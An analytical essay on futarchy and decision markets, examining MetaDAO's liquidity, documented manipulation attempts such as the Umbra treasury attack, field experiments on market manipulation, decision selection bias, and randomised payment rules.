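In a study of 149 Kalshi markets on US inflation figures between 2021 and early 2026, trading volume ranged from seven contracts to more than 11 million but explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. The median forecast missed the official figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the quietest months of 2024, perhaps five or ten serious traders kept the prices accurate while competing for a few thousand dollars. They had built their forecasting models earlier, when casual traders were losing enough money to make the work worthwhile. Its author concludes that a new market may need a subsidy only until a few people have learned to forecast it.

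This is good evidence that an accurate market can be small, but inflation is an unusually favourable subject. A government agency publishes the figure every month by a known method, so traders can reuse a model for years. A DAO hires a particular contractor only once, so traders would have to recover the cost of their research from a single decision, and the vault might cancel their trades.

Other evidence on volume is mixed. The essay cites a finding by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal that 98.7% of political markets on Kalshi and Polymarket had wide price gaps and almost nobody to trade with, yet were well calibrated overall. A study in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found that higher volume went with greater accuracy in markets lasting at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship in shorter ones. It also describes Kalshi's early markets on Covid, which averaged only $8,000 and were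 far off several times. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, a week before the Omicron variant pushed them past it.

The essay's formula also understates how large a pool has to be. Suppose expertise costs $1,000, a low figure for several days' work, and the price is 3% wrong. The formula gives a requirement of about $33,000 of liquidity. But because the price moves as the trader buys, the trader would need to invest about $67,000 to earn $1,000, and a constant-product pool would have to hold $4.5 million for a trade of that size to move the price by only 3%. That is almost twice the average amount that the DAOs in Galaxy's October count each govern by decision market. An even chance of cancellation doubles the requirement to $9 million. For a 10% error with no risk of cancellation, $420,000 is enough. Small pools can therefore reward people for catching large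 mistakes, but not for making fine comparisons.

The subsidy is much smaller than the pool, because the pool loses only what informed traders gain. In the 3% example, the organisation would pay about $1,000 for the research but would have to put $4.5 million, and tokens of equal value, at risk in the pool. Paying an analyst $1,000 for a report would usually be cheaper, but nobody would profit from showing that the analyst was wrong. Cheap AI research could make either option more affordable.

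### What people bet on at Polymarket and Kalshi

Prediction markets in general attract plenty of money. Trading on the two largest, Polymarket and Kalshi, grew from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center. Kalshi handled about 80% of the two companies' trading in one week of September, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). The investment firm a16z crypto put October's notional volume for prediction markets as a whole at $123.6 billion. Notional volume usually counts each contract at the dollar it might pay rather than at its price, so it overstates the money people put in.

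Most of this money has nothing to do with policy or management. The Asterisk study estimates that sports make up about 90% of Kalshi's volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up more than 80% of Polymarket's. Its author runs a company that provides AI forecasts, which compete with prediction markets, but Pew also attributes the growth in mid-2026 largely to sports. Elections attract money mainly when they are famous. Radde (2026) calculated in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* that traders put $2.7 billion into the 2026 US midterms and had already put $3.1 billion into the 2028 presidential race.

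Markets on less exciting questions are much closer in size to MetaDAO's. Asterisk counted 1,710 markets on policy outcomes, such as tariffs and government shutdowns, with $1.42 billion of trading in total. Three subjects accounted for almost half of that money, and the median market in 2025 drew $30,000, close to the $28,000 median in MetaDAO's early records. Polymarket and Kalshi have far more customers than MetaDAO, but evidently few of them trade on any one obscure question.

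A small share of users can account for most of the trading even on a platform with many customers. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) counted 2.39 million active wallets on Polymarket between January 2024 and March 2026. Over the life of the platform's first version, the top 1% of wallets that posted offers accounted for 84% of the money traded on that side, and the top 1% of wallets that accepted offers accounted for 70% on theirs, according to *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026). Kalshi does not publish comparable data about its users.

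Trading can be concentrated across a whole platform without one person controlling the price in each market. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 600 Polymarket markets and found that posted offers in the median market were as spread out as if 32 wallets had each supplied an equal share. In the thinnest markets, however, one to three wallets supplied most of the offers.

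## Attempts to buy a decision

At least twice, someone has put a six-figure sum into MetaDAO's markets to force a proposal through. Other traders stopped them both times. But both attempts were blatant, and a quieter one might have a better chance.

### Ben Hawkins and the cheap tokens

Ben Hawkins, who worked at the Solana Foundation, had missed MetaDAO's first fundraising round. In the DAO's sixth proposal, he asked it to create 1,500 of its META tokens and sell them to him for $50,000, or $33.33 each. META was trading at $55 to $60 at the time, according to Helius, so he was asking for a discount of $32,500 to $40,000 at other holders' expense.

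Hawkins committed more than $250,000 to getting the proposal passed. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, MetaDAO's pseudonymous co-founder Proph3t says that Hawkins put that money, "or a decent amount of it", into the pass market, with bids that implied META would double if he got his tokens. Other traders sold to him because they saw no reason for META to double after the DAO had sold some of it cheaply. If the proposal passed, they could keep his dollars or use them to buy back more META than they had sold. The average pass price still fell short of the 5% margin then required, and the proposal failed.

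Proph3t doesn't identify the sellers. They were probably existing holders, and there had been fewer than a hundred of those at the launch.

The $250,000 was the capital Hawkins used, not the amount he lost. The proposal's failure cancelled his trades in the pass market, so he lost nothing there. He could have lost money only in the fail market, for instance by selling META for less than it was worth, and it is unclear whether he did.

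The cancellation also meant that the traders who sold to him made no profit. By 18 February 2024, when *Proposal 8*, by Hawkins and 0xNallok, put a second offer to the DAO, META was trading at $695.92. At that price the 1,500 tokens would have been worth more than $1 million, so other holders did well to refuse the first offer. The traders who sold to him had taken more risk than it might seem, because if the first offer had passed, anyone who had sold at $110 or $120 and was slow to buy back would have missed most of the rise.

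The second offer also failed, but it is weaker evidence that the market resists manipulation. Hawkins offered $100,000 for up to 500 META, at the pass market's average price or $200, whichever was higher, so bidding up the pass market would have raised his own price. The investment firm Pantera Capital also failed with an offer to buy $50,000 of META at $100 each. Helius cites all three cases as evidence that wealth cannot sway the market, but it describes heavy trading by the buyer only in the first. An offer can fail because its terms are poor, even if nobody tries to manipulate the market.

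MetaDAO conceded in an early guide for organisations considering futarchy that "anyone with sufficient capital can still pass or fail any proposal", but argued that the less popular a proposal is, the more capital this takes.

### The attack on Umbra's treasury

On 31 July 2026, someone submitted a proposal for Umbra, a privacy project that had raised its funds through MetaDAO, to send them 1.57 million USDC, effectively its whole treasury. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* reconstructs the trading. The attacker raised the pass price with a series of small purchases, then sold $103,600 in the fail market, which drove the fail price down to $0.26. At around 18:40 UTC, somebody sold $86,000 in the pass market. Another 67 trades followed within eight minutes, and the pass price fell back below the fail price. The attacker stopped trading soon afterwards, and the proposal failed with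 the pass price 17% below the fail price.

The attacker had deployed about $135,000, less than 9% of the sum they were trying to take. More than three quarters of it went into the fail market. Those trades became final when the proposal failed, so the attacker had sold tokens for less than they were worth and the buyers made a profit. Only the fail trades could have been profitable, because the proposal's failure cancelled the pass trades, although Blockworks Research describes traders as gaining from both sides of the attack, by buying cheap fail tokens and selling expensive pass tokens. If the attacker had traded only in the pass market, as Hawkins mostly seems to have done, the defenders would have earned nothing for stopping the attack.

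This is the best evidence so far that a binding decision market can protect a treasury. The attacker had a large stake in the result and spent real money, and other traders moved the prices back before the decision. But the proposal was about as easy to judge as possible, since no informed holder could think that giving away the treasury would raise the token's value. Even so, the recovery began with a single large sale. If the markets had failed, the people who can cancel proposals on MetaDAO might have stepped in.

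A month earlier, an attacker robbed BonkDAO, which used ordinary token voting. According to Hypernative (2026), a security company, the attacker bought about $4.09 million of the DAO's token, BONK, which was just over 1% of the supply and just enough to meet the approval threshold. Votes against the proposal came to less than a thousandth of the attacker's. The attacker took the treasury, worth about $20 million according to Blockworks Research, then recovered the cost of the attack by withdrawing the tokens used for voting. On MetaDAO, a successful attacker is left holding the pass tokens they overpaid for, in an organisation they have just robbed. Success therefore costs more than it does under voting, but an attacker who fails still loses nothing in the pass market.

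An investor can also use money to decide a result without anyone calling it an attack. In Bankless' *How Futarchy Ends the Rug Pull Era* (2025), Felipe Montealegre, whose firm has invested in MetaDAO, recalls a proposal that the firm thought would harm a project in which it was a very small investor. By his account, the proposal failed largely because the firm bid aggressively for tokens in the fail market. He considers this fair because the firm ended up owning the tokens. If the firm was right about the proposal, this is how futarchy is supposed to work. But a rival could make the same trades to block a good proposal, and would lose only the amount it overpaid for the tokens.

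### When manipulation helps the market

Hanson argues that manipulators can improve prices because whatever they overpay goes to the people who trade against them. The prospect of that gain draws in people who would otherwise have no reason to study the question. According to Helius, Hanson answers the objection that a very rich person could outspend everyone else by saying that even Bill Gates owns only a small fraction of the money in the whole market.

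That reply suits a national market better than a DAO. In May 2026, MetaDAO's own pool could put about $1 million behind a decision, and many people have more than that. Other traders also need time to respond. In an interview summarised by Solana Compass, Hanson says that people most need time to read and discuss a proposal before trading starts, and that a vote held 15 minutes after publication would be much more likely to let bad proposals through.

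The traders must also recognise the manipulation. When Hawkins bid twice the market price, the bid clearly didn't reflect good judgement. But if a price rises by only 4%, the buyer may know something, so a cautious trader may choose not to trade against the rise, or may even buy too.

The subsidy Hanson relies on is also less certain in a decision market than in an ordinary election market. Traders who sell to a manipulator at too high a price in an election market collect once the votes are counted, but defenders who do the same in a pass market collect only if the proposal passes, which means their defence has failed.

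### Experiments in manipulation

In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders an incentive to distort an asset's price. The other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. Such experiments let researchers compare a price with a value they set themselves. But the traders are usually students dealing in abstract information, such as the number of balls in an urn, and researchers can rarely run more than a handful of markets in a study.

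*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), the largest test outside the laboratory, gave a less comforting result. Rasooly and Rozzi traded in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet for reputation and can donate their winnings to charity. They randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that immediately raised the probability by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five points, or no bet. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

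Other traders pushed prices only part of the way back to where they had been, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. After 60 days, prices were still higher in the markets where the researchers had bet on "yes" than they would otherwise have been, and lower where they had bet on "no". The effect was weaker in markets with more traders, more activity or a matching market on another site that people could check. A smaller follow-up, in markets whose currency could be exchanged for US dollars, gave broadly similar results.

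The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than case histories, where nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulator. An earlier experiment by the economist Colin Camerer found almost no lasting effect. He placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. Horse races are held often, so bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be, whereas few people have a firm idea of what a DAO's token would be worth with a new contractor.

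Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their bets had a lasting effect partly because they were small. A shift of five points still left a plausible price, and some traders may have taken it as information. Traders might have reversed a shift large enough to look absurd. This is worrying for decision markets because an attacker on MetaDAO may need to move the price by only 3%, and decisions on MetaDAO close after about three days, while most of the correction on Manifold took place over a week. However, the Manifold traders had no particular reason to expect manipulation, whereas traders in a decision market know that the person asking for money would like the price to be higher.

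The motive behind a large bet can be hard to judge, even in a closely watched market. In October 2024, a French trader used several Polymarket accounts to bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump's election, and the price of a Trump victory rose well above even odds while polls showed a close race. Many people suspected that the trader was trying to create an impression of momentum. Polymarket investigated and said that the trader was acting on personal views about the election. Trump won, and the bets made a very large profit. That outcome helps explain why people hesitate to trade against a big buyer, though it doesn't prove that the October price was right.

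### Holders who won't sell

Proph3t argues in *Revolutionizing Governance*, an episode of the podcast Behind The Screen with Gramajo, that futarchy protects small holders better than voting does. In an ordinary DAO, someone with 51% of the votes can take everything from the other 49%. Under futarchy, they would have to buy out the objectors at more than the market price. *Futarchy: making decisions or preventing mistakes*, an early essay on MetaDAO, makes a similar case and adds that the money needed should be proportional to what the attacker stands to gain.

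*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, published in August 2026, disputes this, because holders who dislike a proposal may still keep their tokens. Suppose a holder thinks a token trading at $1.00 will eventually be worth $1.20. If a wasteful payment would reduce that to $1.18, the holder has reason to oppose the payment but no reason to sell at $1.02.

In the post's main example, a consultant asks a DAO for $1 million for work it doesn't need. The fail price is $1.00, and the token would really be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed. The DAO requires the pass price to be 2% above the fail price, so the consultant must hold it at $1.02 by buying every pass token that others offer at that price. Each one costs the consultant $0.04 more than it is worth. If others sell n tokens, the consultant's gain from passing the proposal is

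$1,000,000 − $0.04n,

which is positive until n reaches 25 million.

| Pass tokens sold to the consultant | Capital needed | Loss on the tokens | Net gain if the proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $10.2 million | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 25 million | $25.5 million | $1 million | None |
| 30 million | $30.6 million | $1.2 million | −$200,000 |

A failed attempt costs the consultant only the price of submitting the proposal.

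The capital column, which the post doesn't calculate, makes the attack look harder. To defend the price against the sale of 10 million tokens, the consultant needs more than $10 million in cash to win $1 million. The organisation must also be large. If the fall to $0.98 reflected only the lost $1 million, there would be 50 million tokens, and the consultant would profit until they had bought half of them. In a DAO with a treasury of $2.3 million, the average in Galaxy's count, a $1 million payment would do far more than 2% damage, and many more holders would want to sell. The post accepts that this attack mainly suits proposals that do mild harm, but argues that holders may tolerate many of those.

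Under MetaDAO's thresholds, an outsider would have to hold the pass price at $1.03, which raises the loss to $0.05 a token and lowers the break-even point to 20 million tokens. If the organisation's own team sponsored the payment, it would pass without manipulation, at a price of $0.98.

Allowing people who own no tokens to short pass tokens would bring in more opposition, but anyone shorting on a large scale would still risk a heavy loss if the consultant turned out to be worth the money.

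### Promises, secrets and threats

The other attacks in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* depend on how the proposer writes the proposal or behaves around it. In one, the proposer times a proposal around unresolved information. This attack depends on what conditional prices measure.

A proposer can buy pass tokens to get a proposal approved, then do the promised work only if the tokens would otherwise lose more than the work costs. Suppose a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver. The proposer holds the pass price at $1.02, although the token would be worth only $0.99 if they took the money and did nothing. If others sell them 4 million pass tokens, not delivering loses them $120,000 on the tokens, which is less than the work would cost. If others sell them 10 million, the loss would be $300,000, so they do the work and the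 tokens become worth what they paid. Delivering becomes the better choice above 6 million tokens, so the DAO gets what it paid for only if enough people bet against the proposal. A contract would solve this if it required delivery, but not if the proposal's wording left delivery to the proposer's discretion.

A vague proposal can deter traders who would otherwise bet against it. In another example, a proposer wants $750,000 for a package of trading services that is actually worth $150,000, and says that the terms must stay confidential until the DAO approves it. A sceptic could sell a million pass tokens at $1.02. If the package is as bad as it looks, the tokens will be worth $0.994 and the sceptic will make $26,000. But if the secret terms are excellent and the token rises to $1.08, the sceptic will lose $60,000. With a 40% chance of excellent terms, the average result is a loss of $8,400.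 Even at 31%, the trade loses money on average, so a sceptic who thinks the proposal is probably bad can still sensibly stay out.

The post argues that secrecy isn't necessarily a bad sign to traders, because honest proposers have a reason to be secretive too. They can buy pass tokens cheaply while others are doubtful and reveal the good news later. This is plausible when a proposer has money to trade with, but many contractors would surely prefer to publish their terms and get paid.

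Someone can also get a proposal passed without trading, by making a threat. Suppose a company that supplies liquidity for a DAO's token asks for a $500,000 renewal that is worth only $100,000, and says it will withdraw if the DAO refuses. The overpayment lowers the pass price to $0.99, but the threat lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965. The proposal now needs a pass price of only about $0.984, so it passes. The prices are accurate, because once the threat exists the token is worth more if the DAO pays. The DAO would do better with a known policy of never giving in, since nobody would then gain by threatening it. A DAO that always picks the option with the higher price cannot commit to that policy, which gives people a reason to look for ways to harm it.

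Such threats require real power over the DAO and little concern for reputation. Few newcomers have that power, and established suppliers usually want to keep their customers. Anonymity and weak legal remedies make threats a greater danger in crypto than in ordinary business.

### Would holders price in future extraction?

A commenter on the post argues that if a DAO approves one exploitative payment, its token should fall by far more than the amount paid, because the DAO can expect more demands. The argument draws on the economist David Friedman's explanation that people refuse to pay even a small tribute because, once they have paid something, there is no obvious point at which to stop. In the commenter's example, someone asked the Kleros cooperative for a developer's job at above the market rate. The pay might have extracted 1% or 2% of the organisation's value, but the commenter would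 have traded the token at a 5% to 10% discount if the request had passed.

A discount of that size would put the token's real value at $0.90 to $0.95 if the $1 million payment were approved. The consultant would lose $0.07 to $0.12 on each token and break even at 8 million to 14 million tokens, down from 25 million. That makes the attack much less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

The post's author answers that futarchy, unlike Friedman's victim, still has a clear boundary after one bad decision, because the next proposal must pass the same test. The commenter responds that if the proposal passed, that would be evidence that such proposals can succeed in this DAO and would encourage others to try. The author accepts that this evidence could lower the pass price and so help block the attack, but asks why one success should predict another and points out that a scandal also attracts defenders.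 The commenter's argument is stronger, because the next proposal would usually face the same thin market and the same passive holders. One success should therefore make traders expect more unless the DAO changes something.

The author's remaining, stronger objection is that a larger discount matters only if it persuades people to sell, and committed holders may value their tokens so far above the market price that even a 10% loss would not persuade them. The reply works better against threats, because a lower pass price can block the proposal without anyone outbidding an attacker. But a threat of enough immediate damage could still outweigh the fear of future demands.

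The author concludes that futarchy based on token prices cannot yet be both secure and open to anyone's proposals. Human reviewers would have to reject vague proposals before trading begins, check that promises are enforceable and refuse requests that come with threats. The author knows of no other defence against all these attacks, but doesn't claim that none is possible.

Reviewers could approve their own harmful proposals and block their opponents' proposals. How serious this risk is depends on their powers. If they can only reject proposals, their own would still have to pass the market, and an outsider's bad proposal would have to get past both the reviewers and the market. But reviewers could also use their veto to reject any proposal to replace them.

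## Whether the price gap measures the effect of a decision

A decision market can favour a harmful proposal even when nobody manipulates it and every trader prices the tokens correctly. Traders in the pass market estimate what the token will be worth in the cases where the proposal passes. The organisation needs to know how much passing it would change the token's value. If V is that value, the market compares

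E[V | pass] with E[V | fail],

while a good decision depends on

E[V | do(pass)] and E[V | do(fail)],

where "do" means that someone imposes the result regardless of circumstances. The two comparisons differ if proposals tend to pass when the organisation is doing well for other reasons. Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, already listed this "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

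Suppose a firm's shares will be worth $120 if demand for its products is strong and $80 if it is weak, with equal chances. Someone proposes a grand headquarters that would cost $5 a share either way. Building it would lower the expected value from $100 to $95. Now suppose the proposal passes in 90% of strong cases and 10% of weak ones. In 100 cases, it passes 50 times, 45 of them strong, and fails 50 times, only five of them strong. The correct prices are

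pass: (45 × $120 + 5 × $80) ÷ 50 − $5 = $111

fail: (5 × $120 + 45 × $80) ÷ 50 = $84.

The headquarters appears to add $27 because the $32 difference due to the firm's circumstances outweighs the $5 cost. The price gap would be misleading even if the link between those circumstances and approval were much weaker. If the proposal passed in 60% of strong cases and 40% of weak ones, the pass and fail prices would be $99 and $96, and the proposal would clear MetaDAO's 3% threshold.

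The bias can also cause good proposals to be rejected. Suppose a rescue plan adds $5 a share but passes in 90% of weak cases and 10% of strong ones. Its pass price would be $89 and its fail price would be $116.

### Where the link could come from

When people make the decision and the market only advises, the decision can reveal what those people know. A board that knows demand is strong may approve the headquarters because it can afford to, and traders will treat approval as good news about demand. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which a board knows exactly what its firm would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Correct prices then favour keeping the executive, although dismissal would be better on average. Hanson designed the example as a worst case, and after trying many other patterns he concluded that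 the problem is rare overall.

The decision and the outcome can also share a cause that neither the board nor the traders control. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, a market links Hillary Clinton's election to a nuclear attack on the United States because both depend on whether Kim Jong-un is still in power.

It is harder to see how the decision could still be linked to demand when prices alone determine it. If traders learn before the decision that demand is strong, the correct prices are $115 with the headquarters and $120 without it. If they learn that demand is weak, the prices are $75 and $80. The price is $5 lower with the headquarters in both cases, so the headquarters is rejected either way. If nobody learns anything, the decision can't depend on demand, so the correct prices are $95 and $100. Hanson therefore argues that selection bias arises only when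 the decision uses information that the prices do not yet contain.

That still leaves the period before prices reflect that information. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, argues that a trader's best bid during this period differs from their true estimate. Suppose a trader thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the coin is flipped only if the contract's final price is above 50 cents. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund. The trader should offer more than 40 cents because others may find out more about the coin. If they discover that it favours heads, the bet goes ahead on good terms, and if they discover the opposite, the trader gets the money back.

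This reasoning doesn't apply to the trader who pushes the price past 50 cents. That trader can't treat the flip as a sign that somebody else knows better, and would lose money on average by paying more than 40 cents. The bias should therefore shrink as the price nears the decision threshold. But MetaDAO's averaging weakens this safeguard, because its decisions depend on 48 hours of prices and a single trade rarely determines the outcome.

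Some critics go further and argue that traders can create the link themselves. If traders believe that firms build grand headquarters only in good times, a correct pass price has to reflect those good times, and that high price helps the proposal pass. Anyone who priced in only the $5 cost would sell pass tokens too cheaply. The critics compare the belief to a superstition that no one can profit from defying. They add that it would be strongest when each trader knows little about the firm's prospects, which is also when a market has the most scattered information to gather.

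The critics also argue that informed traders would benefit from the superstition, because someone with good news could put all their money into the pass market instead of tying up half of it in a market that will be cancelled. This doesn't apply to MetaDAO, whose vault lets one deposit back trades in both markets. It is also unclear that such trading would sustain the belief. A trader with bad news who expected the proposal to fail would sell fail tokens, which would lower the fail price and help the headquarters pass in bad times too. The belief could be self-fulfilling, but the critics have not shown that this would normally happen. They concede that it would do less harm in crypto, where a display of confidence may itself raise a token's price.

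### The coin experiment

In 2025, Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a pair of markets on Manifold. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Twenty-four hours before the markets closed, Bailey would reveal whether coin B always landed heads or always landed tails. The coin with the higher price would then be flipped. Its market would pay $1 for heads, and all trades on the other coin would be cancelled.

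Everyone knew from the start that coin A was slightly better, yet traders bid coin B up to about 90 cents. This was sensible, because if coin B turned out to be the tails version, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. Ninety cents is the right price for someone who thinks there is about a 14% chance that the final prices will select the wrong coin.

Dynomight took the result as proof that conditional prices do not measure the effect of a choice, but acknowledged that the final prices did reflect that effect. Anyone who chose a coin by the early prices would have chosen the worse one. But someone who waited and followed the final prices would get heads about 84% of the time, because they would flip coin B only if it always landed heads, and coin A otherwise.

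Dynomight then described a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day, someone draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the markets immediately, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The markets are as likely to close before the revelation as after it. The chance that coin B is eventually flipped is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, so the correct early price is 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 74 cents. If the markets close early, coin B is flipped even though it is the wrong choice.

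That mistake loses only one percentage point. But coin B would have the higher early price even if its chance of being the heads version were just 43%, and an early close would then lose 17 points. Following the market would still do no worse overall than always flipping coin A, because the gains after a revelation make up for the losses before one. However, the organisation would lose most of the benefit of the information.

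In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that relying on such prices would be a mistake. He says the problem arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and somebody decides after that. He proposes opening a market just before each possible decision and including "wait" as a third option. Combinator's multi-option markets could support this. Traders would then have to estimate the value of waiting, which is probably harder than estimating the value of either coin.

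### Timing and informed traders

Hanson's other remedies are to let people with inside information trade, to announce clearly when the decision will be made, and to measure prices over a short, known period. He would also pay more for information just before that period, so that news comes out before the measurement starts.

MetaDAO uses long averages to protect against manipulation, and a short measuring period would weaken that protection. If news arrives halfway through a 48-hour average, half of the prices behind the decision come from traders who hadn't seen it and may have bid in the hope of a refund. Cutting the period to an hour would remove most of those prices but make it much cheaper to keep the price at a false level. Letting insiders trade is also a problem if they have a say in the decision, because they may favour whichever option makes their own bets pay.

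A proposer can also deliberately create the harmful order of events. In an example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, someone asks a DAO to spend $600,000 on a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will take part. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the exchange and $100,000 without it. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining, so approving the campaign now would lose $280,000 on average. If a $300,000 change in value moves the token price by 1%, the pass price should be about $0.99 against a fail price of $1.00. But if traders expect the proposal to pass only when the exchange joins, they will pay $1.02, which meets the example's 2% threshold.

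By the post's own account, this calculation overstates the effect, since the high price may also let the proposal pass when the exchange stays away. The attack should do little damage if traders price the token correctly. The news concerns only the campaign, so without the campaign the token is worth $1.00 whether or not the exchange would have joined. A correct pass price of $1.02 then means the campaign adds 2% on average in the cases where it passes, including any without the exchange. The $280,000 loss is the average result of approving the campaign in every case, which the market wouldn't do. The headquarters case is more dangerous because strong demand raises the firm's value even if the proposal fails.

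The attack could still work if traders are careless. Each might pay $1.02, assuming somebody else will sell if the exchange declines, and in a three-day market with few participants, perhaps nobody will. Better-informed traders may not prevent this because, according to the post, they may earn more by buying pass tokens early and selling them near the threshold than by betting against the bias. Proposers would then have a reason to add uncertainty even to good proposals.

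### Why a fixed rule can reward false forecasts

A separate problem affects traders who don't care which option wins. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who must hire one of two developers and uses conditional markets to forecast whether each would finish a project on time. The forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for B, but an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

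If the expert honestly raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager hires B, cancels the market on A and pays the expert nothing. The expert earns more by also pushing B's forecast below 70%. The manager then hires A, the worse developer, and pays the expert for correcting A's forecast. The false forecast about B costs the expert nothing because the manager cancels that market.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had proved that no scoring rule (a formula that pays experts for accuracy) can rule this out in a market that always chooses the option with the best forecast. They found that a suitable payment can at least get a single expert to reveal which option is best, but when there are several experts, each one's pay depends on how later experts affect the decision.

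Chen and colleagues extended the result to any rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. Their proof compares two experts who disagree only about an option that the organisation will never choose. Nobody will observe that option's outcome, so both experts would expect the same pay from any given report. No payment rule can therefore make telling the truth strictly more profitable for both. Dynomight's argument that no clever payout can repair futarchy uses the same step.

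Their remedy is to give every option some chance and to divide each payment by the chance of the option chosen. If the chance of option a is dₐ and an accurate forecast would normally earn s, the expert receives s ÷ dₐ when the organisation chooses a. The average payment is

dₐ × (s ÷ dₐ) = s,

which doesn't depend on the decision. If the manager hires A with a probability of 10%, a correction to A's forecast earns ten times the usual amount on the rare occasions when A gets the job. The expert no longer gains by steering the choice.

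The same weighting removes selection bias. In the headquarters example, suppose the 90% and 10% are the published chances of passing. Dividing by these chances makes the 45 strong cases that pass count as 50, and the five weak ones also count as 50. The pass price becomes $95 and the fail price $100, which is the true comparison.

The proof assumes that each expert treats a forecast as their only one, so it doesn't rule out an expert misleading other traders first and profiting from them later. It also doesn't cover experts who have a stake in the decision itself, such as a consultant's fee.

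The theorem shows that traders can have an incentive to mislead, but not that they will act on it, so it is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. In simulations reported in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), software agents could manipulate and exploit a fixed rule, while a random rule gave them proper incentives. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner and colleagues found that manipulation may not matter much, in which case a fixed rule makes better decisions because it adds less noise. Human traders may not notice the opportunity to manipulate, so this finding is less reassuring if programs do much of the trading.

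Some designs avoid or limit the randomness. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that a fixed rule can reward honesty if people report simultaneously and can't see one another's reports, since each must then allow for any decision. This method can't be used in a market while it displays its prices. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying experts to forecast something observable that stands in for the consequences of each option, so that their pay doesn't depend on the choice. The method is only as good as the stand-in. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) keeps the randomness but sets the chance of each option by a vote informed by the forecasts. It uses the weighting by Chen and colleagues to stop people from voting for whatever would make their forecasts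 pay.

### What randomising would cost

Deciding a few proposals by coin flip isn't enough to make the price gap measure a decision's effect if all trades stand unweighted. In the headquarters example, about 84% of decisions would have to be random before the fail price rose above the pass price. An organisation that wants to randomise only 1% of decisions must either cancel the trades on the other 99% or pay traders in inverse proportion to each option's chance of being chosen.

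#### Cancelling the other trades

With cancellation, trades in the pass market stand only if the proposal falls in the random 1% and the coin flip also comes up pass, a 1 in 200 chance. Suppose a trader puts $10,000 into pass tokens that are 3% too cheap. The trader gains $300 if the trade stands, so the expected profit is $1.50. Locking up $10,000 for three days costs about $4.10 in lost interest at 5% a year, so the tokens would have to be more than 8% too cheap for the trader to break even. If research costs another $1,000, a 3% error would justify the work only in a pool holding at least about $900 million.

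Cancellation corrects an honest error in prices, but it also makes manipulation nearly free. The consultant who loses $400,000 on 10 million overpriced pass tokens to win a $1 million payment would lose that money only once in 200 attempts, an average of $2,000 per attempt. The decision would still follow the consultant's prices in the 99% of cases where all the trades are cancelled.

#### Paying in inverse proportion

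Inverse payment avoids that weakness. If the market favours a proposal, it passes 99.5% of the time and the consultant loses about the same $400,000 as before. If other traders push the market against it, the consultant's pass trades count only once in 200 times, but the gain or loss is then 200 times the usual size. A failed attempt would therefore no longer be free, and the traders who stopped it would profit on average. Today the vault's cancellations prevent them from doing so.

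It is difficult to find someone who can cover the losses, because a $400,000 loss becomes $80 million when an option with a 0.5% chance of being chosen is chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) solves this for traders by having them buy contracts in advance, so they can't lose more than they spent. A winning contract on such an option pays $200 instead of $1. If the forecast is 60%, the contract still costs 60 cents, and the buyer almost always loses all of it because the organisation chooses another option.

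The organisation then carries the risk. If it sells 10,000 of these contracts for $6,000, it may owe $2 million. It can't cap this liability in advance, because traders can buy any number of contracts on a single option. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on the risk. A related idea is to sell traders claims that pay $1 only if the random draw occurs, at about half a cent each, and accept those claims as collateral. This would free most of the locked capital, but the seller of the claims would need large reserves or many unrelated markets to spread the risk.

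#### Carrying out bad options

If an organisation settles 1% of its decisions by coin flip, it carries out the worse option about once in every 200 decisions. If a DAO is worth $30 million and a mistake costs 3% of its value, the average loss is $4,500 per decision. Many organisations could accept that for ordinary spending.

A random draw would not be acceptable for every proposal. The proposal to send away Umbra's treasury would have had a one in 200 chance of passing, however firmly traders opposed it. Anyone who could keep submitting such proposals would have a 50% chance of emptying the treasury after about 140 attempts. A developer could hardly release a dangerous AI model because of the same draw. Someone would have to remove unacceptable options beforehand, which would give that person a veto.

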